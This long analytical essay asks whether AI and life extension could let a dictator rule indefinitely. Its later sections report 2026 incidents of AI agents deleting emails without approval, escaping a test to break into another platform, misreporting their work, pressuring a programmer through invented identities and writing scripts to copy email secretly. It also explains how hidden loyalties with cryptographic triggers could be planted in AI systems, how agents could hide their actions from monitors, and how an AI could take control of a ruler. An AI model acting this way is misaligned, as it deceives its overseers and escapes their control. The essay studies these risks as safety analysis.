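Removing ageing alone adds two and a half years to the dictator's expected reign. Making him politically secure but leaving him mortal adds about 38. Doing both adds 990 years, about 25 times the sum of the separate gains. While the political risk is 8%, a dictator who avoids a natural death is likely to be overthrown fairly soon anyway. Once the political risk is close to zero, natural death is nearly the only thing that ends his rule, so removing it makes his expected reign 21 times as long.

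An immortal dictator may therefore be alarming or a minor worry, depending on whether he still needs other people to stay in power. Sandberg's four years is a sensible guess if rulers still depend on generals and police chiefs, but if loyal AI has replaced those people, longevity research becomes one of the most important developments for the regime.

This result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which is fifty times lower than the yearly risk of overthrow for monarchs, the safest leaders in the Geddes data. If AI stabilisation reduced the political risk only to 1% a year, an ageless ruler could expect a century in power, which is long but far from permanent.

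The figure of 48 years, on the other hand, is too high, because it assumes a steady 2% chance of dying. The real risk is well below 2% at fifty and far above it at ninety, so a man who took power at fifty would seldom live to rule for 48 years. Ageing comes close to setting a maximum length for a reign, so the table understates the difference between a mortal ruler and an ageless one.

The example also treats politics and health as separate, but an ailing ruler is easier to overthrow. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, use the leader's health, among other factors, to estimate the risks of coup and revolution. Old age also forces the question of succession, which is dangerous in itself. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz mention Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, whose plan to hand power to his son caused elite unrest that helped bring him down in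 his eighties, and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, whom the army removed when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev chose a successor in 2019, who pushed him out of his remaining post within three years. A ruler who stayed young would not have to take these risks, so a cure for ageing might reduce his political risk as well.

A longer life could also raise the risk of a coup. An ambitious deputy to an old dictator has a reason to wait, because he may get his chance when the dictator dies. If the dictator will never die, the deputy gains nothing by waiting and has more reason to act now. We can't estimate the strength of this effect from historical data, because every deputy so far has served a ruler who was going to die. A ruler with AI ministers would have no such deputies to worry about, provided the AI really was loyal.

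### How far off an ageless ruler is

Dictators have long wanted to extend their lives. According to Wiblin and Harris, Stalin had a life-extension programme meant to make him immortal. On 3 September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing the subject as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter spoke of replacing human organs repeatedly, so that people might grow younger and even become immortal. Xi answered that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century.

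As far as anyone outside their circles knows, neither man has such a treatment. Sandberg said in 2018 that interventions against ageing were starting to work really well in the laboratory but would take a long while to reach the clinic. That is still a fair description in 2026. Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice, and companies are working on ways to make old cells behave like young ones, but nobody has shown that any treatment stops or reverses ageing in people. The longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122. Organ transplants, the method in the Beijing conversation, can replace a failing heart or kidney, but they leave the patient with the same ageing brain.

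The third premise therefore depends on medicine that does not exist. It might arrive much sooner if AI speeds up biological research, as 80,000 Hours suggests. A ruler with a monopoly on advanced AI could direct that research toward his own health first.

A longer life would make less difference than an endless one. Suppose a dictator takes power at fifty and medicine keeps him fit until 150. If his risk of being removed for political reasons is 8% a year, his chance of still being in office at 150 is about one in 4,000. If the risk is 0.1% a year, his chance is 90%. But he then dies, and the regime faces a succession unless he has left an AI to keep ruling in his name.

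People who did not age would still die of accidents, infections and violence. If, for illustration, these gave an ageless ruler a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, he could expect to live for about 2,000 years and would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 10,000. Adding this risk to the 0.1% yearly political risk would cut his expected reign from 1,000 years to about 670. He could lower this risk by never travelling and by keeping AI doctors at his side. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, he would have to reduce his yearly risk of death from all causes to about 1 in 1.4 million.

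## Checking whether AI could replace the people a ruler needs

In the example of the ageless dictator, a thousand-year reign depended on a political risk of only 0.1% a year. AI could reduce the risk that far only if it could do the jobs of the people who might turn on a ruler, and would keep doing them for one man.

### What soldiers, officials and workers can refuse

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always have the greater force. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to win over the mamelukes, the soldiers he relied on to control them.

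Soldiers sometimes switch sides. In December 1989 the Romanian army went over to the protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the country for 24 years, was dead within days. Officials seldom mutiny, but they can mislead a ruler, who learns about his country mostly from their reports. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials claimed harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. Workers can cut off a ruler's income. Strikes in Iran's oilfields in late 1978 stopped most of the Shah's oil exports, and he left the country in January 1979.

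Loyal AI would take away most of this power to refuse. The population could no longer hurt the regime by refusing to cooperate, since nothing essential would depend on them. They would have to act, for example by building a weapon or breaking into a data centre, which is much easier to detect than reluctance.

An army of drones needs fuel, spare parts and computer chips, so a ruler with robot soldiers and human chip engineers still depends on people, though on fewer of them. To escape that dependence, he would need AI and robots to run the mines, power stations and factories as well. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which is far beyond anything that exists.

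Total surveillance would also be expensive at first. The paper's benchmark is a set of eight A100 processors, chips widely used to run AI models. In 2022 the set cost about $10 an hour to rent and probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running one set day and night for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to about 6% of world output. Computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and at those rates such a fall would take about 8 to 26 years. A regime would probably need far less than one full-time watcher per person.

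### How one man could come to command the AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, the Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), identifies three risk factors for a seizure of power with AI: systems loyal to one person, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

A head of government could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is loyal to him personally, and defend this as the normal chain of command. Human officers follow orders too, but many have sworn an oath to a constitution or a country, and some would refuse orders that break it. An AI officer would have a comparable limit only if somebody had built one in.

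The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could give an AI system a hidden loyalty without holding public office. They could train it to behave well in every test but serve them when they tried to seize power. If an army bought that system for its robots, the plotters would have troops inside the army. If the AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Exclusive access would let a few people use thousands of copies of the best model while their opponents had only older models. Those few people could gain influence through steps that look ordinary, until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

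Once in power, the ruler would still want open loyalty and exclusive access, but hidden loyalties would become a danger to him. Other people would have written the software that brought him to power, and one of them might have kept secret access to it. He could not inspect the systems himself, so the engineers who audited them might be the last people he depended on. He could dismiss them only if he relied on AI to check that his AI systems were loyal.

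### Storing the orders

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from a regime that already has this kind of control and examines whether it could pursue the same aims for millions of years. The regime would have to preserve a record of those aims, carry them out faithfully and keep anyone from interfering.

Writing preserves aims poorly because it leaves so much out. For example, we can't work out from the Bible what its writers would have thought of gene editing. A future regime could instead store a mind and consult it. If brain emulation ever becomes possible, this might be a computer model of the ruler's brain detailed enough to think as he does. Otherwise, it might be an AI that had spent years questioning him about hard cases.

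Digital storage also allows a regime to correct errors. Suppose it keeps several copies of the ruler's orders and compares them every day. Each copy has a 0.001 chance of having picked up an error since the last check, and the system restores whatever version most of the copies contain. With three copies, this fails only if at least two have gone wrong:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 failures in a million checks. With seven copies, at least four have to fail on the same check. There are 35 ways to pick four copies out of seven, so the chance is about 35 × 0.001⁴, or 3.5 in 100 billion.

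| Copies | Chance of failure per check | Over a million years of daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Certain to fail, usually within three years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | Practically certain to fail, after about 900 years on average |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | About a 1.3% chance of failing |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | About a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing |

Real computers are much more reliable than this, and engineers have more efficient methods than majority voting. So a regime with even modest resources could keep its files intact as long as it kept its computers running.

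The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one copy going wrong makes it no more likely that another will. This is reasonable for stray hardware faults, but not if a single event can damage every copy, such as a bad software update or an attack by a hacker with the right password. Storing copies far apart protects them from earthquakes but not from events like these. If such an event had a one-in-a-million chance of happening between checks, the chance of failure would be at least one in a million, however many copies the ruler made.

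Copying also preserves any mistakes in the original. If the ruler dictated a list of families to bar from office and got a name wrong, all seven copies would keep the wrong name. They would also keep an order he worded correctly but had not thought through.

### Carrying the orders out

An AI can have a perfect copy of its orders and still not follow them. The alignment problem is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that nobody has solved it. But it argues that a dominant regime would face an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so the ruler would not have to control anything cleverer than people. He could ban competing AI, so it would matter less if his own were slow and expensive to check. Its aims would not have to match his exactly, because an AI with slightly different aims that never has to hand over power may still serve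 his better than successive generations of human officials.

Error correction ensures that an AI's program runs as written, but the AI can still learn something that changes its goals. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and an AI's might be too. The concepts in its orders could also shift. After five centuries, an AI ordered to protect "the nation" might have to decide whether the nation includes digital minds.

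The paper's main remedy is to limit the power of any system that has learned a lot since its last inspection. The regime could reset an AI police chief to a tested state every night. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it and veto anything dangerous. For a difficult decision, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them debate. Testers could also stage fake crises and examine a system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If an argument repeatedly led systems to reject their orders, the regime could shield them from it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and new technology altogether.

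Testing works only if the testers can produce the situation in which a system would misbehave. The paper gives the example of a system that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of one enormous number. The testers could not find those factors, but a plotter who had made the number by multiplying two large primes would know them and could use them to trigger a hidden loyalty. The regime would then have to find the disloyalty by examining the system's internal workings, and nobody yet knows how well that would work on advanced AI.

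The paper concludes that a regime could more likely than not practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though the paper cannot rule out every source of drift. That seems reasonable for a regime with plenty of time and no competitors, but it is less reassuring for a ruler who has just taken power and has to trust the systems he already has.

### Rivals and other outside threats

A regime that controlled the whole world could keep spare copies of everything it needed on every continent. A volcanic eruption that blocked sunlight for years could kill billions of people, but nuclear-powered machines would survive. The regime would also have to stop anyone from building serious weapons or escaping into space to found a stronger civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* finds all this feasible, with some doubt about computer security, because one hack might compromise a single worldwide system.

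However, this argument is about a regime that has already beaten everyone else. Today, a dictator would still face rival powers, some with nuclear weapons, that could attack him, sabotage his data centres or smuggle in their own AI systems. Even one capable rival would also make it dangerous for him to freeze technology to keep his AI stable. Japan, for example, almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

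One reply is that a large enough lead in AI would let him defeat or intimidate the others. Another is that the rivals might agree to a compromise. The paper suggests that states with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce one and give those systems the weapons to do it. Several dictators could use such a treaty to guarantee one another's rule, which would leave their subjects no better off.

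Neither outcome is assured, and even a small remaining threat from abroad would greatly shorten the ageless ruler's expected reign. If foreign rivals had a 0.5% chance of bringing him down each year, on top of the 0.1% chance from everything else, his expected reign would fall from 1,000 years to about 170. The argument's second premise, that the ruler has no rivals, therefore has to be almost exactly true.

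### Orders that outlive the ruler

Software does not age, so a dictator could try to have his AI rule after his death. He might leave written rules, an AI trained to judge as he would, or an emulation of his own brain. Written rules would not cover situations he had not foreseen. A trained AI would have to predict what he would have wanted, and after a few centuries nobody could check its predictions. An emulation's views might change, as his own might have, unless the regime restarted it from the same saved state for every decision.

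If an AI's only goal is to do what one ruler tells it, his sudden death could leave it with nothing to do. It might stop, keep carrying out his last instructions indefinitely, or obey anyone who could imitate his voice. A careful ruler would therefore write standing orders in advance and keep the right to change them.

Some system would then have to determine when the orders take effect, and any system that could certify his death could also end his rule while he was still alive. He could require several systems to agree, but they might share a fault.

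Succession by AI would also remove the easiest way out of the dictatorship, which is for the ruler to relent. One-man rule would be over, but his subjects might have even less hope than before, unless the AI drifted or broke down.

### Is immortality enough?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks arguments like these infer too much from immortality. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he objects that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. One can easily imagine immortals competing, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria, which do compete, were immortal. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Even software "rots", meaning it gradually stops working properly.

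He is right that living forever does not make anyone a world ruler. The only route to a takeover he finds remotely adequate is "foom", a very rapid jump in which one AI becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he doubts it will happen. This is a good reason to think a world dictatorship may never arise. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one would last if it did arise, which is all that *AGI and Lock-in* tries to show.

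The reply to the objection about stable values is that the paper does not rely on immortality. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them and competitors put pressure on them. The regime would have no new people in charge and no competitors. Software usually degrades because the systems around it change or because programmers keep editing it. A regime that controlled its own hardware could keep running the same program and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. However, Hanson's point that people's values change over their lives still applies to the ruler.

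He adds that any power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, but most people would call a dictatorship that lasted that long permanent.

### Could the AI take over from the ruler?

A dictator who hands his government to AI might lose control to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in an interview published as Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to this than democracies. In a dictatorship, an AI might need to manipulate only one man, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a talk on archive.tw, Harari says that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. The ruler also couldn't control the AI with the usual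 threats, such as being sent to the gulag, as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out.

One of Harari's examples is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control most of what reached him. For several years Sejanus was close to being the real ruler. Tiberius had him killed in AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him about Sejanus. Tiberius was saved because he still had a source of information that Sejanus did not control. A ruler whose mail, ministers and bodyguards were all AI might have no independent source of information.

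The danger begins with the coup. One reader of the Forethought report commented that anyone who attempts a coup with AI makes it easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it.

A ruler could reduce this danger by using several separately built systems that report on one another, by keeping a few human advisers, or by banning AI much cleverer than people. A ban would fit the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that human-level AI would be enough. But human advisers would make him slightly dependent on people again, and a ban is safe only if no rival ignores it. If he had needed superintelligence to defeat his rivals, he would already have run the risk that the ban was meant to avoid.

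If an AI gained control of the ruler, the personal dictatorship would end, perhaps without his noticing. But his subjects would gain nothing unless the AI's goals happened to include their freedom. Harari's argument is therefore strong reason to doubt that one man would stay in charge for very long, but only weak reason to expect his subjects to be free afterwards.

### AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

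Events in 2026 give some evidence of how obedient AI currently is. Companies gave more work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and the agents repeatedly did things nobody had authorised.

In February, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing without her approval. It began deleting them anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent apparently lost her instruction when it compressed a very full inbox to fit its working memory. A ruler's agents could lose an order in the same way, even if the ruler kept perfect copies of it. The same article reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of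 test runs.

Some incidents were more serious. In July, agents from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* also lists intrusions by Anthropic and Google models. In ten of 122 runs of an exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations online. In the worst case, the agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. The institute had deliberately used loose restrictions, as ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* notes, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the article also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted publicly and found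 698 incidents of deployed AI acting against users' intentions or concealing its actions. People are more likely to post a conversation when something odd happens, so the true rate is probably lower.

In September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better than earlier models at completing complex tasks. Training the model to push through obstacles had apparently made it worse at recognising which ones it should respect. OpenAI has not abandoned the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to find the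 cause and train later versions to behave correctly.

OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 18 November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thought the cause might be a safety measure, training intended to help models resist malicious instructions, though Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company as uncertain.

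A dictator could not safely hand his state to systems like these. Most of them overstepped while pursuing an assigned task, which he may tolerate as he would from an overzealous policeman, but he would object to a bodyguard that misreported what it had done. Identical copies would also share any fault that came from training, so a majority vote among them could not remove it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in November, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" He was asking about humanity as a whole, but a world dictator would face the same problem and would have fewer people to help him solve it.

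Still, a few bad months at the leading companies are weak evidence about what a regime could achieve in a hundred years. The companies were racing one another to build powerful systems, whereas a secure ruler could use weaker, slower and more thoroughly tested ones. The evidence is more relevant to his first years, when he would have to choose between acting early with AI he could not rely on and waiting while his rivals caught up.

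### Rules against helping a dictator

AI companies can try to train their models to refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude AI models to think and behave. It lists a few things that Claude should never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The reasoning is close to Hume's. People who grabbed power have always needed many others to cooperate, so Claude should think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

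If the training worked, it would restore part of the check on rulers that automation removes. A president who replaced his soldiers with such systems would find that they also refused some orders, and the head of an AI company could not simply order its models to help him take over. He would need to retrain them, which takes time and expertise and might alert his colleagues.

The rule works only if the model recognises what it is being used for. Would-be dictators often take small, mostly legal steps, and a plotter could divide his plan into harmless-looking tasks for thousands of separate copies, none of which is given the whole plan. The training also has to work, and a model that does not reliably stay within its instructions may not reliably refuse a bad one. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and other developers can train theirs differently.

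Even if a model always refused to help a usurper, whoever controlled its training could change that. The constitution asks Claude to withdraw its help if someone has stolen it or bypassed Anthropic's proper procedures, but even then not to deceive, sabotage or resist retraining. This limit makes sense because an AI that fought back whenever it judged its controllers illegitimate would be very dangerous if it judged wrongly, and it might be impossible to correct. But the more willing an AI is to accept correction, the more easily a thief with enough computers could train away its refusals and make it loyal to himself.

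For this reason, the Forethought report does not rely on the model to refuse. Besides the audits for hidden loyalties, it recommends giving several independent parties access to the best systems and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. A plotter would then have to corrupt several organisations at once. Audits also have weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

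All these safeguards work best before anyone has taken over, while there are still courts, competing companies and engineers who can resign. They could make an AI-stabilised dictatorship less likely to begin but would do little to shorten one, because a ruler who controlled the training of every important model could remove the models' refusals and shut down the auditors.

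## Judging whether the ruler's personality would soften with age

If loyal AI protects a ruler from everyone else and medicine protects him from old age, his regime lasts until he decides to end it. We can hope that he would, because people seem to mellow with age. Many psychologists think that agreeableness, which covers compassion, politeness and trust, rises during adulthood. A ruler who lived for centuries would have far longer to mellow than anyone has had, so he might become kind enough to relax his control and eventually give up power.

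For ageing to end the dictatorship by softening the ruler's personality, agreeableness would have to keep rising for much longer than a normal lifetime, and do so in the sort of man who seizes power. An agreeable ruler would also have to be willing to give up that power.

### Agreeableness over an ordinary lifetime

Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits that personality psychologists most often measure, usually by questionnaire. The others are conscientiousness, extraversion, openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant feelings). Researchers usually express changes in these traits in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Someone one standard deviation above the average in agreeableness scores higher than about 84% of people.

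The early evidence gives little support to the hope that a ruler would soften with age. Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer (2006), in *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course*, combined 92 samples from studies that had tested the same people more than once. Conscientiousness and emotional stability rose, especially between the ages of 20 and 40, but agreeableness changed only in old age. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, added newer studies with data on more than 240,000 people. Willroth, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of Personality Trait Level and Change With Mortality Risk*, summarise it as finding instead that agreeableness rises in young adulthood and that all of the Big Five traits fall late in life.

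The most recent large study found a small rise in agreeableness with age. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) used eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands to try to separate the effects of age from those of birth year and survey year. Average agreeableness rose by 0.22 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90 (99% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.39), which would make the average ninety-year-old more agreeable than about 59% of fifteen-year-olds. That averages about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, though agreeableness fell at some ages and rose at others.

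Other studies found no gain in agreeableness. Graham, Weston and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectories of Big Five Personality Traits*, ran the same analysis on 16 samples, mostly of middle-aged and older adults, with over 60,000 people in all. Their estimate was slightly positive, but its margin of error included zero. The blog post *The Myth of Lifelong Personality Development* (Replication Index, 2021) criticises them for suggesting, even tentatively, that the trait may rise. In its own analysis of a German survey, agreeableness fell with age. The fall was small in most versions of the analysis and large in one, which by the post's own account may overcorrect. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for 12 years and found that all five traits declined slightly.

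Old people may also seem kinder than young people partly because unkind people die sooner. Willroth and colleagues pooled 11 samples and found that more agreeable people had a lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.88). If that ratio is for a difference of one standard deviation, the survivors' average agreeableness is about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the whole generation's was by the time half of the generation has died. This effect can't soften an individual ruler, because it changes who is left in the group and not anyone's personality.

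The average person probably becomes a little more agreeable over a lifetime, but may not. Wright and colleagues found larger changes in other traits. Between the ages of 15 and 90, neuroticism fell by 0.40 standard deviations and openness by 0.54, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. A ruler who followed these averages would become calmer and better organised, and might order fewer purges. He would also become less open to new ideas, including the idea of giving up power.

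### A thousand years of small gains

Some estimates of personality change are larger. Replication Index cites a 2019 review by Costa, McCrae and Löckenhoff, which put typical changes at about one T-score point, or 0.1 standard deviations, a decade. If a ruler's agreeableness rose at that rate for a thousand years, it would increase by ten standard deviations.

The figure of ten standard deviations has no meaning, because standard deviations describe how much living people differ. If agreeableness follows a bell curve, the most agreeable of eight billion people is only about six above the average, and nobody knows what a person at ten would be like. The questionnaires couldn't measure such a person either. If people rate themselves from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest possible score is only two standard deviations above the average.

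The rise must therefore level off, if it continues at all, and we don't know where. One simple way to model this is to let the trait approach a limit, *L*, ever more slowly. If the gain starts at 0.1 standard deviations a decade, then after *t* decades it is

*L* × (1 − e^(−0.1*t*/*L*))

With a low limit, a high limit and no limit at all, the gains are:

| Limit of the gain | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
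|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 10 |

After fifty years, longer than nearly all personality studies last, the gains in agreeableness under these curves differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Studies have conflicting results on whether agreeableness rises at all, so they cannot be used to distinguish the curves. After a thousand years, though, a ruler on one curve would be only slightly kinder than he was, while a ruler on another would have gone from well below average to well above it.

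The answer also depends on which part of life one extrapolates from. The same method applied to the decline that the 2022 meta-analysis found in old age could predict a ruler who becomes crueller every century. If medicine keeps a man's body and brain at forty, it is also unclear whether his personality at two hundred should resemble that of a very old man or a man of forty.

### Would the causes of mellowing affect him?

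Choosing between these curves would require knowing why people change. Psychologists have several theories but cannot yet say how much each explains. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021) conclude in their review, *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, that genes and experience both contribute. However, single genes have tiny effects, and the effects of particular life events are small and hard to replicate.

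Costa and McCrae think that personality matures on a biological schedule, much as the body does, and finishes by about 30. In the German data that Replication Index analysed, conscientiousness stopped rising at around 35. If biology explains most of the change, a man who takes power at fifty has already finished maturing, and another nine hundred years would not make him more mature.

A second theory is that people become more patient and reliable as they commit to social roles, because employers, partners and children expect it of them. Bleidorn and colleagues found that moving from school to college or work was repeatedly associated with a rise in agreeableness, but the evidence on marriage was less consistent, and becoming a parent seemed to make little difference. The largest gain was in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, where the agreeableness of 244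 medical students rose by 0.72 standard deviations between their first and sixth years. This is more than three times the lifetime gain in Wright's surveys, though some of the rise may have come from growing up.

Roles shape personality partly because other people can enforce them. A young doctor who is rude to patients will hear about it from them or from a senior colleague, and may not get the next job. A world dictator has no colleagues, and his AI officials will serve him however he treats them. He might sincerely try to be a father to his people, but he would also decide what that role requires.

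The third theory, psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, holds that people who feel their time is running short care more about emotionally satisfying experiences and less about preparing for a distant future. They see fewer people and concentrate on those they love. A mortal dictator of eighty might therefore tire of politics and want to spend his last years with his grandchildren. An ageless one could expect to have time for both politics and family. At eight hundred, he might still plan as a young man does, and so have reason to keep acquiring things that could be useful later.

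However, he would also escape some of the reasons that people become less agreeable. One explanation for the decline in agreeableness in old age is that people who are losing their health, friends and mental sharpness give up activities they can no longer manage, some of which, such as keeping up a wide circle of acquaintances, require them to be pleasant. A ruler who stayed healthy would not suffer these losses. Agelessness would therefore remove some of the pressure both to soften and to harden. Going by these theories, he might stay roughly as he was in middle age, though I am too unsure to call this my best guess.

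### Starting far below the average

All these averages describe ordinary people, and the man who seizes the world is unlikely to be one. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with malevolent personalities often rise to power. By malevolent they mean people with highly elevated levels of at least some of four overlapping traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends.
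- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

Hitler ordered that the deaths of the men who plotted against him in 1944 be filmed, and Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Two mechanisms could bring such men to power. Machiavellians and narcissists tend to want power more than other people do, and where the rule of law has broken down, anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage.

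Althaus and Baumann admit that it is hard to judge the personality of someone long dead, and that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Selection for malevolent traits might also work differently in an AI-assisted coup. A chief executive who built secret loyalties into his company's AI systems would need to be ambitious and deceitful, but he wouldn't have had to survive decades of purges. Even so, a plot to rule everyone forever would probably attract few people of average agreeableness.

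Suppose the ruler starts 2.5 standard deviations below average in agreeableness, lower than more than 99% of people. The whole lifetime gain that Wright and colleagues measured would raise him to about 2.3 below average, and he would still be less agreeable than roughly 99% of people.

A better hope is that individuals change more than averages do. Psychologists measure this by rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two different times. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, while 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. Bleidorn and colleagues put the correlation at 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years, and at only about 0.2 over thirty years or more in one study. If scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best forecast of a later score is the first score multiplied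 by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, the forecast for a man who scored 2.5 standard deviations below the average is that he will score only 0.5 below it decades later.

This forecast is too optimistic for a dictator. Questionnaires are imprecise, so some people with extreme scores were never as extreme as they seemed, whereas a tyrant's character shows in years of conduct. An analysis of 12 years of German data by Replication Index (2019) also suggests that the correlation does not keep falling towards zero. About 69% of the variation in agreeableness reflected lasting differences between people, and the rest consisted of temporary departures that mostly faded within four years. On that model, the forecast for the ruler settles at about 1.7 standard deviations below the average, which is still less agreeable than about 96% of people.

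Temporary departures from the ruler's usual level of agreeableness could matter in a very long reign, because he could end it with a single order. Suppose his usual level is 1.7 below the average, and that every four years he has a new departure of the size found in the German data. He has about a 25% chance of being at least as agreeable as the average person at some point in a thousand years. If his usual level is 2.5 below, the chance is less than 0.1%. Both figures rely on the extreme tail of a bell curve, so they mainly show how much the result depends on his usual level.

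The ruler's personality may not have a fixed level that it returns to. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 studies, found that people differ in how their traits change at every age, and that these differences are larger over longer intervals. These findings count against the idea that everyone has such a set point. But agreeableness was one of the two traits whose changes varied least between people, and a ruler without a set point could become crueller as well as kinder.

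There is less evidence on malevolent traits themselves. Althaus and Baumann describe them as relatively stable over the lifespan, citing a single study, and note that no established treatment exists. The 2022 meta-analysis, however, found measures of maladaptive traits less stable than measures of adaptive ones. Malevolent traits might therefore change, but this finding does not show that they would improve.

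Even a real improvement in the ruler's personality might make him more dangerous. A common psychopathy test separates core traits of cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt from a second group that includes impulsiveness and reactive anger. Althaus and Baumann think that people with the core traits but not the impulsiveness are probably more dangerous than people with both. If age made a callous ruler more disciplined, he would make fewer of the rash mistakes that might otherwise weaken his hold on power.

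The ruler could also seek help to change his personality. Wright and colleagues mention promising early evidence that people can change their traits deliberately, and superintelligent doctors might have far better methods. But he would first have to want to change. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an essay on how bad values might survive careful thought, points out that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, while others endorse them and see empathy as weakness.

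### How dictators have behaved in old age

Several notorious dictators did not mellow with age. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward at 64 and the Cultural Revolution at 72. Stalin was 74 when his government accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. His successors dropped the case within weeks of his death. This hardening may help explain why repression tends to ease once a long-serving ruler is gone.

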